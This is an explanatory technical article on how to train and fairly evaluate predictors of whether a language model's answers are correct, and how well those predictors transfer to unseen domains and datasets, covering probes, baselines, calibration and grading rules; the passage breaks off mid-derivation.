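# Training correctness predictors for language models on varied data so that they transfer to new domains

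## Correctness predictors and the loss of accuracy on new domains

A correctness predictor estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a question is right, or would be right if the model gave one. Language models, the programs behind chatbots, write text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. The model assigns each token a probability, but Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that nothing in this process gives the probability that the whole answer is correct. A separate system has to estimate that. One use is triage, in which software acts on the answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person.

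*No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral 7B Instruct, a small open model, gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882. The question, the answer and the label "wrong" make one graded example, and Mistral is the target model, meaning the model whose answers are judged. Researchers train a predictor on graded examples, often thousands of them, from one or more source datasets. They hope it will also work on a held-out domain, which is a dataset or family of tasks not used in training. It usually works less well there, and sometimes hardly at all.

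### What the predictor receives

Some predictors receive only the question. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) calls the output of such a predictor P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. This score is available before the target model has written anything, so an operator can use it to decide whether to run that model.

Other predictors receive the answer too. The simplest method, which Kadavath and colleagues called P(True), needs no training. It shows a model the question with a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and uses the probability the model gives to "true". A trained judge also predicts whether an answer is correct, but it learns from graded examples first. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), for instance, describes a judge made from the open model Qwen3-8B that rates the answers of other models.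 Alves and Vermeersch trained ordinary classifiers on numerical summaries of the passage, question and answer, for cases where a company sells access to a model but doesn't reveal its internals.

Terminology varies between papers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses "P(True)" for a prompt that shows only the question. In the older terminology, such a prompt is a way of getting P(IK).

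Because the inputs differ, the best possible predictions differ too. Suppose a target model's sampled answers to a question are right seven times in ten. The best possible P(IK) is then 0.7, whereas the best possible prediction for a particular answer is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Yang and colleagues prove that when a question-only prediction is measured against single answers, its expected squared error exceeds its squared error against the true success rate by exactly the variance of the outcomes, here 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. A perfect P(IK) of 0.7 therefore still has an average squared error of 0.21, so comparing it directly with a judge that sees the answer would be unfair.

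### Probes, fine-tuning and adapters

A language model sends each token through a stack of layers, and at every layer it represents the token as a long list of numbers, the hidden activations. Gemma 2 2B, the target model that Alves and Vermeersch used, has 26 layers and 2,304 numbers per token at each. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes such a list as its input while the language model itself stays frozen. Theirs takes the last layer's activations at the final token of the answer, rescales them to a list z, and computes

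p = σ(w · z + b)

where training sets the weights w and the offset b, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. That leaves 2,305 numbers to learn. Fitting them took under two minutes once the activations were in storage.

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues built an even simpler probe that needs only the question. They recorded the model's activations at the question's last token, before it generated an answer. They averaged these activations separately for questions the model went on to get right and questions it got wrong, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. A new question's score is the position of its activations along that direction. The scores rank questions but are not probabilities, though a further step could convert them. A question about Milne's birth year was among the highest-scoring questions the model got wrong, an example of the errors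 such a probe can miss.

Fine-tuning goes further and changes the language model's own weights, so that the whole network adapts to the prediction task. Updating billions of weights takes a lot of compute and memory, and a common way to reduce this is the low-rank adapter, which *LoRA* (2021) introduced. The original weights stay frozen, and training adjusts only small matrices added to each layer. For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has about 16.8 million entries. A correction of the same shape can be made by multiplying a 4,096 by 8 matrix with an 8 by 4,096 matrix, which together have only about 65,500 trainable numbers. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method could cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

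### Ranking and calibration

A predictor can order answers well and still output probabilities that are badly off. Five invented predictions are enough to show it.

| Score | Answer | Score minus 0.45 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | right | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | wrong | 0.45 |
| 0.85 | right | 0.40 |
| 0.80 | wrong | 0.35 |
| 0.75 | wrong | 0.30 |

The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one. For example, two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. If the correct answer has the higher score in five of them, the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Assigning scores at random gives an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

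Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far confidence scores are from observed accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average score and observed accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps. For example, if there are five predictions, all in one bin, with an average score of 0.85 and an accuracy of 0.40, the ECE is 0.45, which is very poor.

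The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each score and its outcome, counting right as 1 and wrong as 0, and it is sensitive to both faults. Here it is 0.41. A predictor that output the base rate of 0.4, the share of questions the target model gets right, for every question would have a better Brier score, 0.24, and an ECE of zero, but it could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

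The last column of the table shows the effect of subtracting 0.45 from every score. This removes the gap and lowers the Brier score to 0.205, while the order of the answers and the AUROC stay the same. In practice, recalibration fits a simple map of this kind on a small labelled sample. Such a map can't improve a poor ranking, because it keeps the answers in the same order.

Real predictors can also rank answers well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. The probe that Alves and Vermeersch trained had an AUROC of 0.88 but an ECE of 0.22, and its Brier score of 0.16 only matched that of a constant guess at the base rate. Recalibration lowered its ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09. The target model's stated confidence, a number it wrote out along with its answer, had an ECE of 0.07 without recalibration, but its AUROC was only 0.57. Choosing between the two by ECE alone, before recalibrating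 the probe, would have favored stated confidence even though it barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones.

### The 2022 experiment

Researchers have trained correctness predictors on more than one kind of data since at least 2020. In *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) trained a small classifier to predict when a question-answering model was right. The classifier used seven features, including the length of the passage and the model's top five probabilities. Its training set mixed examples from the model's source data with examples from a known outside source.

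Kadavath and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, tried the idea on a language model of 52 billion parameters. For each training question they sampled 30 answers and graded them, and the share that was correct became the target for P(IK). To the model they added a value head, an extra output that turns the activations at the question's last token into a single score, and they fine-tuned the entire network along with it. (They had also tried having the model write its confidence as a percentage, but early runs showed no major gain.)

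The researchers trained one version of the classifier only on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. They trained another on TriviaQA and three more tasks: LAMBADA, where the model had to predict a missing word in a story passage; machine-generated arithmetic problems; and Python functions from GitHub, where the model had to write code that passed the project's tests. They tested both versions on all four tasks and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

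| Test task | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on TriviaQA | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Mixed arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python synthesis | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

GSM8K is the only test of transfer here, because neither classifier was trained on it. AUROC on GSM8K rose from 0.624 with the TriviaQA classifier to 0.752 with the four-task classifier. The four-task classifier also scored much higher on LAMBADA, Python and arithmetic, but those gains come from training on the tested tasks, which the TriviaQA classifier was not trained on. They do show how much a predictor's AUROC drops without such training, by about 0.25 on LAMBADA.

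That is a real improvement, but it was measured on one held-out task with one model, and it is hard to say how much of it came from variety. One of the added tasks was arithmetic, which is closely related to maths word problems. Adding three tasks also added their graded examples, so the training set became larger as well as more varied.

Calibration was consistently weaker than ranking. The TriviaQA classifier ranked arithmetic problems almost perfectly but still had a Brier score of 0.194. On LAMBADA its scores were uniformly too low, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 that comes from answering 0.5 every time. On GSM8K the TriviaQA classifier was mostly underconfident, while the four-task classifier was overconfident. Kadavath and colleagues consider the four-task classifier better calibrated overall, but they warn that the GSM8K Brier scores favor any predictor that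 gives low probabilities, since the model got most of those problems wrong. The shift from underconfidence to overconfidence still matters in a triage system, because it means less wasted time for reviewers but more wrong answers getting through.

Other results from the same experiment are more encouraging. Transfer generally improved with model size. P(IK) rose when the researchers added part of a worked solution after a GSM8K problem as a hint, and it rose more consistently with the four-task classifier. Misleading hints raised it less than good ones, and hints taken from a different problem lowered it. The classifier gave an obscure question about a state's rodeo hall of fame a P(IK) of 18% by itself and 78% when the relevant Wikipedia article came before it, although it had trained only on bare questions. P(IK) therefore depends on more than a question's topic, and in a side comparison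 of two models, a small part of it was specific to the model.

GSM8K is now easy for some small open models. Yang and colleagues measured success rates of 93% to 96% for three of them, so repeating a GSM8K experiment with those models would produce few wrong answers for a correctness predictor to detect.

### How much later predictors lose

Correctness predictors trained on trivia still transfer poorly to word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained their question-only probe on TriviaQA for six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. AUROC was 0.73 to 0.83 on new TriviaQA questions, 0.73 to 0.88 on naming the country a city belongs to, and 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums, but only 0.50 to 0.60 on GSM8K word problems. Training on 2,560 trivia questions worked as well as training on the full set of about 48,500, and AUROC on GSM8K stayed near chance at every training size. The same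 study trained classifiers on embeddings of the question text, with no access to the target model's activations. These mostly did better than the probe on TriviaQA, but their AUROC fell to between 0.34 and 0.53 on the sums.

Researchers disagree about what carries over when a correctness predictor works on a new domain. If a model had a single internal signal of correctness for all tasks, a probe that found it on one dataset should work on the others. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) argues against such a signal. Its probes beat chance on new datasets, but the probabilities of the answer's tokens, which are available without a probe, could account for most of that success. Two years later, however, Alves and Vermeersch found that their probe beat the token probabilities by 0.09 AUROC on six datasets absent from training, about the same as its lead of 0.08 on datasets it was trained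 on. All six pair a question with a passage, as did nearly all of the training data, so they differed less from it than mathematics differs from trivia.

How much accuracy a correctness predictor loses on a new domain may also depend on the target model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) transferred probes among three datasets without refitting them and compared their accuracy with a baseline that always guesses the more common label. For a Llama model, the probes' margin over this baseline shrank only from 18.9 percentage points to 15.2 after transfer. Transferred probes for Gemma and Qwen models were, on average, less accurate than the baseline.

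Judges trained as separate models also have trouble with new domains. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) reports that both probes and separate judges improved calibration in the domain they were trained on but did not consistently keep the gains on unfamiliar code and factual questions. The judge in *Generalized Correctness Models* transferred more easily to new model families than to a new dataset. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reports a more positive result. Its P(IK) classifiers, trained only on the question set ARC, showed "a degree of generalization" to other tasks, including GSM8K.

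A modest fall in AUROC can accompany a large practical loss. The AUROC of Alves and Vermeersch's probe fell from 0.88 on in-domain data to an average of 0.82 on the six new datasets. On in-domain data, a system that had to be right 95% of the time could accept 62.1% of the answers without review. On the new datasets it could accept only 20.7%, even with a threshold chosen afresh on those answers. Part of the drop comes from the target model's lower accuracy, which was 65% on the new questions and 81% on the old ones, and the experiment cannot separate this from the predictor's decline. The experiment also used a single small model, and about 98% of the graded examples came from one dataset.

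### The choices a builder faces

Anyone who wants a predictor that transfers better than these should choose the test tasks before the training set, because a task that also appears in the training data no longer measures transfer. The next step is to set grading rules so that "correct" means the same thing in every source dataset. The builder then decides which source datasets to use and how many. The datasets also need balancing if one domain supplies most of the examples, or if the target model gets nearly everything right in one dataset and nearly everything wrong in another.

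The simplest approach is pooling, which means merging all the graded examples and training one predictor on them with an ordinary loss. Methods designed for unseen domains are more complicated, which is justified only if they outperform pooling. Besides activations, the predictor can use the target model's stated confidence or its sampling consistency, which is how much its repeated answers to the same question agree. If a probe on a frozen model is too weak, the builder can fine-tune a model on the graded examples, or go further and use reinforcement learning to reward a model for stating probabilities that match its results. The builder also has to choose whether to train on the answers of one target model or many.

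## Designing a test of transfer before building the training set

A predictor trained on TriviaQA could be tested on new TriviaQA questions, a different trivia dataset, or algebra problems, and a paper could describe any of these as a test on unseen data. These tests differ greatly in difficulty, and each requires the builder to keep different data out of the training set.

### What to withhold

In an example-withheld test, every dataset contributes to training and only the test questions are new, so the test measures performance on familiar material. A dataset-withheld test leaves one whole dataset out of training but keeps others that call on the same skill. A family-withheld test leaves those out too, so a predictor tested on maths has trained on no maths. The 2022 GSM8K result falls between a dataset-withheld and a family-withheld test, since the four-task classifier had trained on arithmetic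 but not on word problems.

The usual way to run a dataset-withheld test is leave-one-dataset-out testing. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), which applies it to classifiers that detect malicious prompts, defines the score for dataset Dᵢ as

LODOᵢ = Metric(f trained on every dataset except Dᵢ, tested on Dᵢ)

With six datasets, the builder trains six predictors and gets a score for each. The same paper also withholds entire categories of attack, which corresponds to withholding a family.

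Rotating the held-out dataset matters because scores vary so much between datasets. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) ran the test on four datasets with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. An existing detector had a macro-F1 score (its average F1 score across the two classes, out of 100) of 73.9 on TriviaQA but only 56.2 on the exam questions of MMLU. The paper's training method added about four points on TriviaQA and three on MMLU, far less than the gap between the two datasets. One possible reason for the gap is that the training data included a dataset similar to TriviaQA, the open-ended version of Natural Questions.

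*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) trained detectors on two question-answering datasets and tested them on a third. Both its new method and an ordinary linear probe did poorly, and only the test on TriviaQA gave a clearly meaningful result. Testing on TriviaQA alone would have made the detectors seem to transfer much better than they did.

### Choosing settings and measuring uncertainty

Training a probe requires choosing a layer, a token position and a strength of regularization (a penalty on large weights). Trying every layer on the held-out domain and reporting the best one leaks information from the test. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Vladimir Kazei shuffled the correctness labels so there was nothing to learn. The best of a model's 29 layers still beat a text classifier by 0.6 percentage points on average, and by more than 1.3 points in about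 one shuffle in twenty.

Leakage can even account for most of a method's apparent gains. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) cites an observation by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz about Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with misleading colors. Most of the gains from specialized training methods on that dataset vanished once researchers stopped using the test environment to choose settings.

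*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) describes two legitimate ways to choose settings. One uses validation examples from the training domains, which works if the best setting for familiar data is also the best for new data. The other repeats the leave-one-out procedure inside the training set, withholding each training domain in turn and keeping the setting with the best average score. This assumes that the training and test domains come from a common distribution of domains. The second method is better for a correctness predictor because it favors settings that transfer. The paper also covers "oracle" selection, which uses validation data from the test domain. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) measured how much oracle selection inflates accuracy and found less inflation with several test domains, since a single setting can't easily fit them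 all.

Choosing a probe's layer without using the test data need not reduce accuracy. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) withheld each of 30 logical structures in turn and chose the layer using only the other 29. For their smallest model, they chose layer 18 in all 30 rounds, and the result was within 0.001 of the score from the less careful procedure.

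Uncertainty also has two sources, the choice of test questions and the choice of datasets. Resampling the questions shows how much a score might change with other questions from the same dataset, but not how much it might change on other datasets, which a claim of transfer is about. A cluster bootstrap addresses this by drawing whole groups at random, with repeats, and recomputing the result each time. Villuri and colleagues resampled logical structures. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026), which infers what kind of data an adapter was trained on, resampled whole datasets because two training runs on one dataset are not independent evidence.

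### Token probabilities and the ten-dataset study

An AUROC of 0.70 on a new domain means little if a method that needs no training also gets 0.70. The easiest baseline to compute uses the target model's own token probabilities, or its logits, the raw scores the model converts into probabilities. *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, by Orgad, Toker and colleagues, shows how much this comparison can change a conclusion.

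They used four models: Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The ten datasets covered trivia, film roles, questions with and without supporting passages, pronoun puzzles, logical inference between sentences, maths problems and the sentiment of film reviews. Most had 10,000 training and 10,000 test questions, but the maths set had about 2,000 for training and 650 for testing. The models gave free-form answers, and the researchers graded most of them by string matching and left out refusals.

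Their probe was a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token. It worked best on the tokens of the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. When the training and test questions came from the same dataset, the probe on the last answer token had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.97 on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

Orgad and colleagues then trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on the other nine. Most of the AUROC scores were above 0.5, but the probes rarely beat a simple baseline, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. The exceptions were mostly pairs of datasets that need similar skills, such as trivia and film roles, or pronoun puzzles and sentence inference. Probes trained on trivia also did unexpectedly well on maths, which the researchers could not explain.

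Two of their choices favored the probe. They picked the layer and token that worked best on the test dataset, and they counted an AUROC below 0.5 as its mirror image, so that 0.3 became 0.7, even though a predictor that ranks answers backwards is worse than none in use. The probes still did badly, which makes the negative result more convincing. The successes among the pronoun and inference tasks deserve more caution, because the logit baseline there was close to guessing, at 0.48 to 0.54 on the instruction-tuned Mistral, and was therefore easy to beat.

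*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) supports the skill-specific reading. Probes trained on different tasks mostly had weight vectors pointing in very different directions, and they transferred only where the directions were similar. The results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also fit this reading. On other knowledge datasets, their trivia-trained probe beat methods that had no access to activations, but it failed on word problems.

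The ten-dataset study and the work on geometry do not show whether varied training would help, because both trained each probe on a single dataset. A predictor that outperforms the token probabilities uses information beyond the confidence already present in the output, but that information could still come from the wording or difficulty of the question.

### Untrained P(True)

Asking the target model whether its answer is true, a method called P(True), takes only one more short query. If a trained predictor can't beat this baseline, training it on graded examples was no help. The baseline is weak for small models. Orgad and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.68 for P(True) on the instruction-tuned Mistral.

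Beating it also doesn't show what the predictor has learned. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, sampled eight answers per question from four models and asked each model to judge one of its right answers and one of its wrong ones. In the informative cases, the model rejected a right answer or endorsed a wrong one. A direction computed from correctness labels on maths or film questions and applied to the other domain ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight comparisons. The direction therefore tracked the model's judgement of its answer more closely than the answer's correctness.

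A predictor could therefore beat P(True) just by measuring the model's opinion of an answer more precisely than a yes-or-no question does. Reporting AUROC separately on the cases where P(True) is wrong would show whether this is happening. Lu kept only confident judgements, so the experiment doesn't show how common such cases are in ordinary use.

### A text-only classifier

This baseline trains on the same graded examples and receives the same text as the predictor, but no activations or token probabilities. It can be very simple. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), prompt length alone predicted better than chance whether a model's code would be correct.

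Villuri and colleagues had models write logical conclusions and compared probes on the models' activations with ten features of the visible answer, such as its length and format. With two language models as graders, the ten features had an AUROC of 0.947 under transfer for a 4-billion-parameter model, against 0.818 for the activations. The models' errors were often fragments or half-finished conclusions, which are easy to spot from the text. When the task was to judge a conclusion supplied by the researchers, the activations of a smaller model gave 0.964, while a frozen text encoder gave only 0.642.

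Beating a text-only classifier rules out only the cues that classifier can pick up. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tried several text-only classifiers and found that, across questions, hidden activations did not beat all of them. The builder should compare against the strongest text model the budget allows.

### A question-difficulty rating

Some questions are hard for nearly every model, and a predictor can do well just by recognizing them. Kazei tested this in November 2026 on Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, using 784 questions in science, history, culture and cinema. Labels for expected difficulty marked 143 questions as well known, 153 as obscure, and 488 as being about events after the models' training data was supposed to end.

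The probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model began to answer. Kazei reduced them to 16 dimensions, fitted a logistic regression, and tested it on one fifth of the questions at a time. The strongest baseline on all three models combined the question's subject and difficulty label with simple features of its text, such as its length and any year it mentions.

| Accuracy in predicting correctness | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
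|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the more common label | 70.0% | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| Text features, subject and difficulty label | 80.0% | 88.0% | 91.8% |
| Probe | 82.4% | 89.7% | 94.3% |

The probe beats constant guessing by 12 to 25 points, but it beats the difficulty baseline by only about two. For Qwen, that smaller lead is less than the typical variation between fifths of the data.

However, the question set gives the difficulty label an unusual advantage. Llama answered 80.7% of the older questions correctly and 0.2% of the recent ones, so the label was almost enough to predict whether its answer was right. On samples with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, Llama's probe beat the strongest question-based baseline by 21 points on TriviaQA and 25 on PopQA, another set of factual questions. Qwen's probe led by 10 and 4 points. Kazei wrote the difficulty label for the 784 questions,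 so these larger leads may not have been measured against an equally strong control.

Builders without annotators can rate a problem's difficulty by how often other models get it wrong. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) found that this rating partly agrees with human judgements. Builders should leave the target model out of that group, or its own mistakes will affect the rating.

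A predictor that outperforms a difficulty rating does more than separate easy questions from hard ones, though this evidence is only as good as the rating. If the predictor receives answers, a stricter test compares its scores for right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. A predictor that performs worse than the rating may still be useful for triage, since hard questions need more review.

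### A plan for six datasets

Suppose a builder has three families of two datasets each: factual recall (TriviaQA and PopQA), mathematics (GSM8K and the harder MATH problems), and reading comprehension (HotpotQA and Natural Questions with passages). The target model must answer a fair number of questions wrong in each. Ten final runs cover all three settings.

| Runs | Training data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
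| 1 | All six datasets | New questions from each |
| 6 | Five datasets | The sixth |
| 3 | Two families | Both datasets of the third family |

Every final run should train on the same number of graded examples, say 8,000, so that the size and variety of the training set don't change together as they did in the 2022 experiment. To choose a layer and penalty, the builder tests each candidate combination by repeating the leave-one-out procedure inside the training data, withholding one dataset at a time in the six runs that hold out a dataset and one family at a time in the three that hold out a family. The single run on all six datasets can use ordinary validation examples for this choice.

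The builder should fix the families, the splits, the candidate settings and the scoring script before training anything. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* did this and ran its final script once. The main published table could look like this one, whose numbers are all invented. Every entry except the share correct is an AUROC computed within one dataset, so that recognizing which datasets are easy doesn't raise a predictor's score.

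| Test dataset | Share correct | Predictor, examples withheld | Predictor, dataset withheld | Predictor, family withheld | Token probabilities | P(True) | Text only | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 65% | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| PopQA | 30% | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GSM8K | 60% | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
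| MATH | 35% | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| HotpotQA | 55% | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| Natural Questions | 70% | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The text-only column comes from the dataset-withheld runs, so the family-withheld runs need their own text-only score. With one dataset withheld, the predictor's leads over the best baseline in each row are 0.09, 0.07, 0.05, 0.02, −0.01 and −0.04, averaging 0.03. If resampling questions gives each lead a standard error of 0.01, the 95% interval for the average is about 0.02 to 0.04, which looks like a clear success.

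Computing the interval over datasets changes the conclusion. The six leads have a standard deviation s of 0.049, so the standard error of their average is s/√6, or 0.020. With six values, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.57, and the interval runs from −0.02 to 0.08. The builder can't conclude that the predictor would beat the baselines on a seventh dataset. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because sibling datasets resemble each other and the six runs share most of their training data. When the builder withholds the whole family, the predictor does worse than the best baseline on five of the six datasets.

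A second table should give Brier scores in the same layout, before and after recalibration. If the builder recalibrates with labelled examples from the test dataset, the column heading should include the number of examples, because the predictor has then used some data from the domain that is meant to be new to it.

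## Grading answers consistently across datasets

"Correct" often means different things in different datasets, because datasets come with different grading rules and researchers who reuse a dataset may replace its rule with another. A test across six datasets, however, depends on the word having the same meaning in all of them.

### How graders decide that an answer is correct

Software can grade some tasks mechanically. On a multiple-choice question, it compares the letter the model chose with the answer key. On a maths problem, it compares the final number, and on a programming task it runs unit tests, which check that the code returns the expected outputs. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) calls a grading rule exact when it always gives the same verdict and has no settings to choose, as with unit tests.

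Free-text answers are harder to grade. Exact match accepts an answer only if it is identical to a reference answer, usually after software strips capitals and punctuation. ROUGE-L is more lenient. It finds the longest run of words, L, that the answer and the reference share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and computes

P = L / (words in the answer), R = L / (words in the reference), F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

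An answer passes if its F1 score is above a threshold. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found that published thresholds for ROUGE scores range from 0.1 to 1.0. The most flexible grader is a language model. Unlike a correctness predictor, it is given the reference answer and only has to check whether the two answers agree.

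Three examples from *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) show how these rules come apart.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L F1 | Passes at 0.3 | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | no | 0.15 | no | yes |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | 0.50 | yes | no |
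| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | no | 0 | no | yes |

The Austen answer fails because only one of its twelve words is in the reference. It would pass a rule that requires only that the whole reference appear in the answer, which is the same as requiring R = 1. When Santilli and colleagues compared graders with human annotators on 450 answers, only the judges agreed with the humans more closely than this rule did. However, a model can pass this rule by listing several guesses.

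The number of reference answers also matters, because exact match will reject more good answers when the list is short. In *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025), HotpotQA questions had one correct answer, while questions in the biomedical set BioASQ had between 1 and 15 reference answers.

Papers also differ in how they grade refusals. *The Illusion of Progress* counts "I don't know" as wrong, *CHORD* (2026) puts it in the same class as correct answers, and Orgad and colleagues left refusals out. This choice can have a large effect on measured accuracy. In one setting of *The Illusion of Progress*, a Llama model refused 924 of 4,150 SQuAD questions. Its accuracy was 18% with refusals counted as wrong, but would have been about 24% with them left out and about 41% with them counted as correct.

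### Three things a label can mean

*Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) separates errors of fact from unfaithfulness to the context. Suppose a passage misprints the date of *Pride and Prejudice* as 1831, and a model has to say, from the passage, when the book came out. The answer "1831" is false but supported by the passage, while the true date, 1813, is unsupported. If a researcher instead writes the sentence "The novel appeared in 1831" and labels it false, the label is accurate but doesn't record whether any target model would make the mistake.

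A pooled dataset can contain labels that mark wrong answers by the target model, false statements written by someone else, and responses that a supplied text doesn't support. Papers on "hallucination detection" use all three kinds. Training a correctness predictor requires labels for the target model's own answers, and the other labels come from tasks that are at best related.

Probes trained on labels for unsupported text transfer unevenly, even to datasets with the same kind of label. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained probes on RAGTruth, a set of responses in which human annotators marked every unsupported passage. A response counted as bad if it had at least one such passage. The probes took their input from an "observer", a language model that reads the context, question and response but did not write the response. The researchers tried four observers and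 tested the probes on another dataset, HaluEval, without retraining.

| Task | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on HaluEval |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.858–0.870 | 0.837–0.943 |
| Summarization | 0.770–0.838 | 0.643–0.704 |
| Dialogue | not in RAGTruth | 0.682–0.804 |

Question answering transferred well, and three of the four observers did better on HaluEval. Rathmayr and colleagues suggest that dialogue did worse because the training data contained no dialogue. That can't explain the drop of 0.10 to 0.17 on summarization, which was in the training data. Different annotation habits are one possible cause, but the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of differences in the texts or in the models that wrote the responses.

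In the same paper, probes trained on question-answering data, labelled by word overlap with a reference answer, had an AUROC of only 0.64 to 0.72 on RAGTruth, although they had at least six times as many examples. These probes also trained without context passages and used activations from other layers and observers at lower numerical precision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the drop in AUROC came from the labels. The result is still a good reason to train on data that resembles the intended use.

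### What changes when the grader changes

*The Illusion of Progress* took answers from a Llama and a Mistral model on three question-answering datasets and graded them twice, once with ROUGE-L at a threshold of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as judge. It then measured how well several detectors that need no labelled training data picked out the wrong answers. These are some of the AUROC scores for Mistral on the open-ended version of Natural Questions.

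| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| EigenScore (spread of activations over repeated answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (from the average token probability) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings over repeated answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |

Answer length is the best of the four detectors under ROUGE because, as the Austen example shows, ROUGE gives long answers low scores whether or not they are right. Under the judge, semantic entropy is best. The paper reports that perplexity's AUROC fell by 45.9%, but this is relative to the lower score; relative to the original 0.852, the fall is 31%. Both figures understate the change, because perplexity lost about three quarters of its lead over guessing. For the Llama model, however, perplexity's average AUROC was slightly higher under the judge (0.725) than under ROUGE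 (0.715).

Three annotators graded 200 of Mistral's answers to check which grader was more accurate. Both graders caught 96% of the answers that the annotators called wrong. But only 40% of the answers that ROUGE marked wrong were actually wrong, compared with 74% for the judge. The paper says it chose these answers because the two graders disagreed on them, so these rates don't describe an ordinary sample. But if the graders had disagreed on every answer, the shares of errors they caught would add up to 100%, and here they add up to 191%. Either the graders agreed on some of the 200 answers, or the table has a mistake. The finding that judges agree with people better than ROUGE does is better supported than these exact rates, since Santilli and colleagues found the same on their own 450 answers.

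Ielanskyi and colleagues found that judges and word-overlap rules often ranked the same methods differently, so researchers could pick the grader that favors their preferred method. Perplexity was among the top three methods in 12.5% of their comparisons when they averaged over several judges, and in 44% when they chose the grader that suited it best. Judges also differ from one another, so with a single judge the standard deviation of a method's AUROC could reach 0.04, as large as many published differences between methods. Averaging the AUROC over four judges roughly halved that standard deviation, and adding judges beyond about ten brought smaller gains.

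### The cost of wrong labels

Some label errors only move the measured AUROC toward 0.5, by an amount that is easy to calculate. Suppose the true AUROC is A, a share a of the answers labelled correct are really wrong, and a share b of those labelled wrong are really correct. Suppose also that the errors are independent of the predictor's score, given whether the answer is really correct. The measured AUROC is then the probability that a random answer labelled correct has a higher score than a random answer labelled wrong.

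| Answer labelled correct | Answer labelled wrong | Probability of the pair | Chance that the first scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| really correct | really wrong | (1 − a)(1 − b) | A |
| really wrong | really correct | ab | 1 − A |
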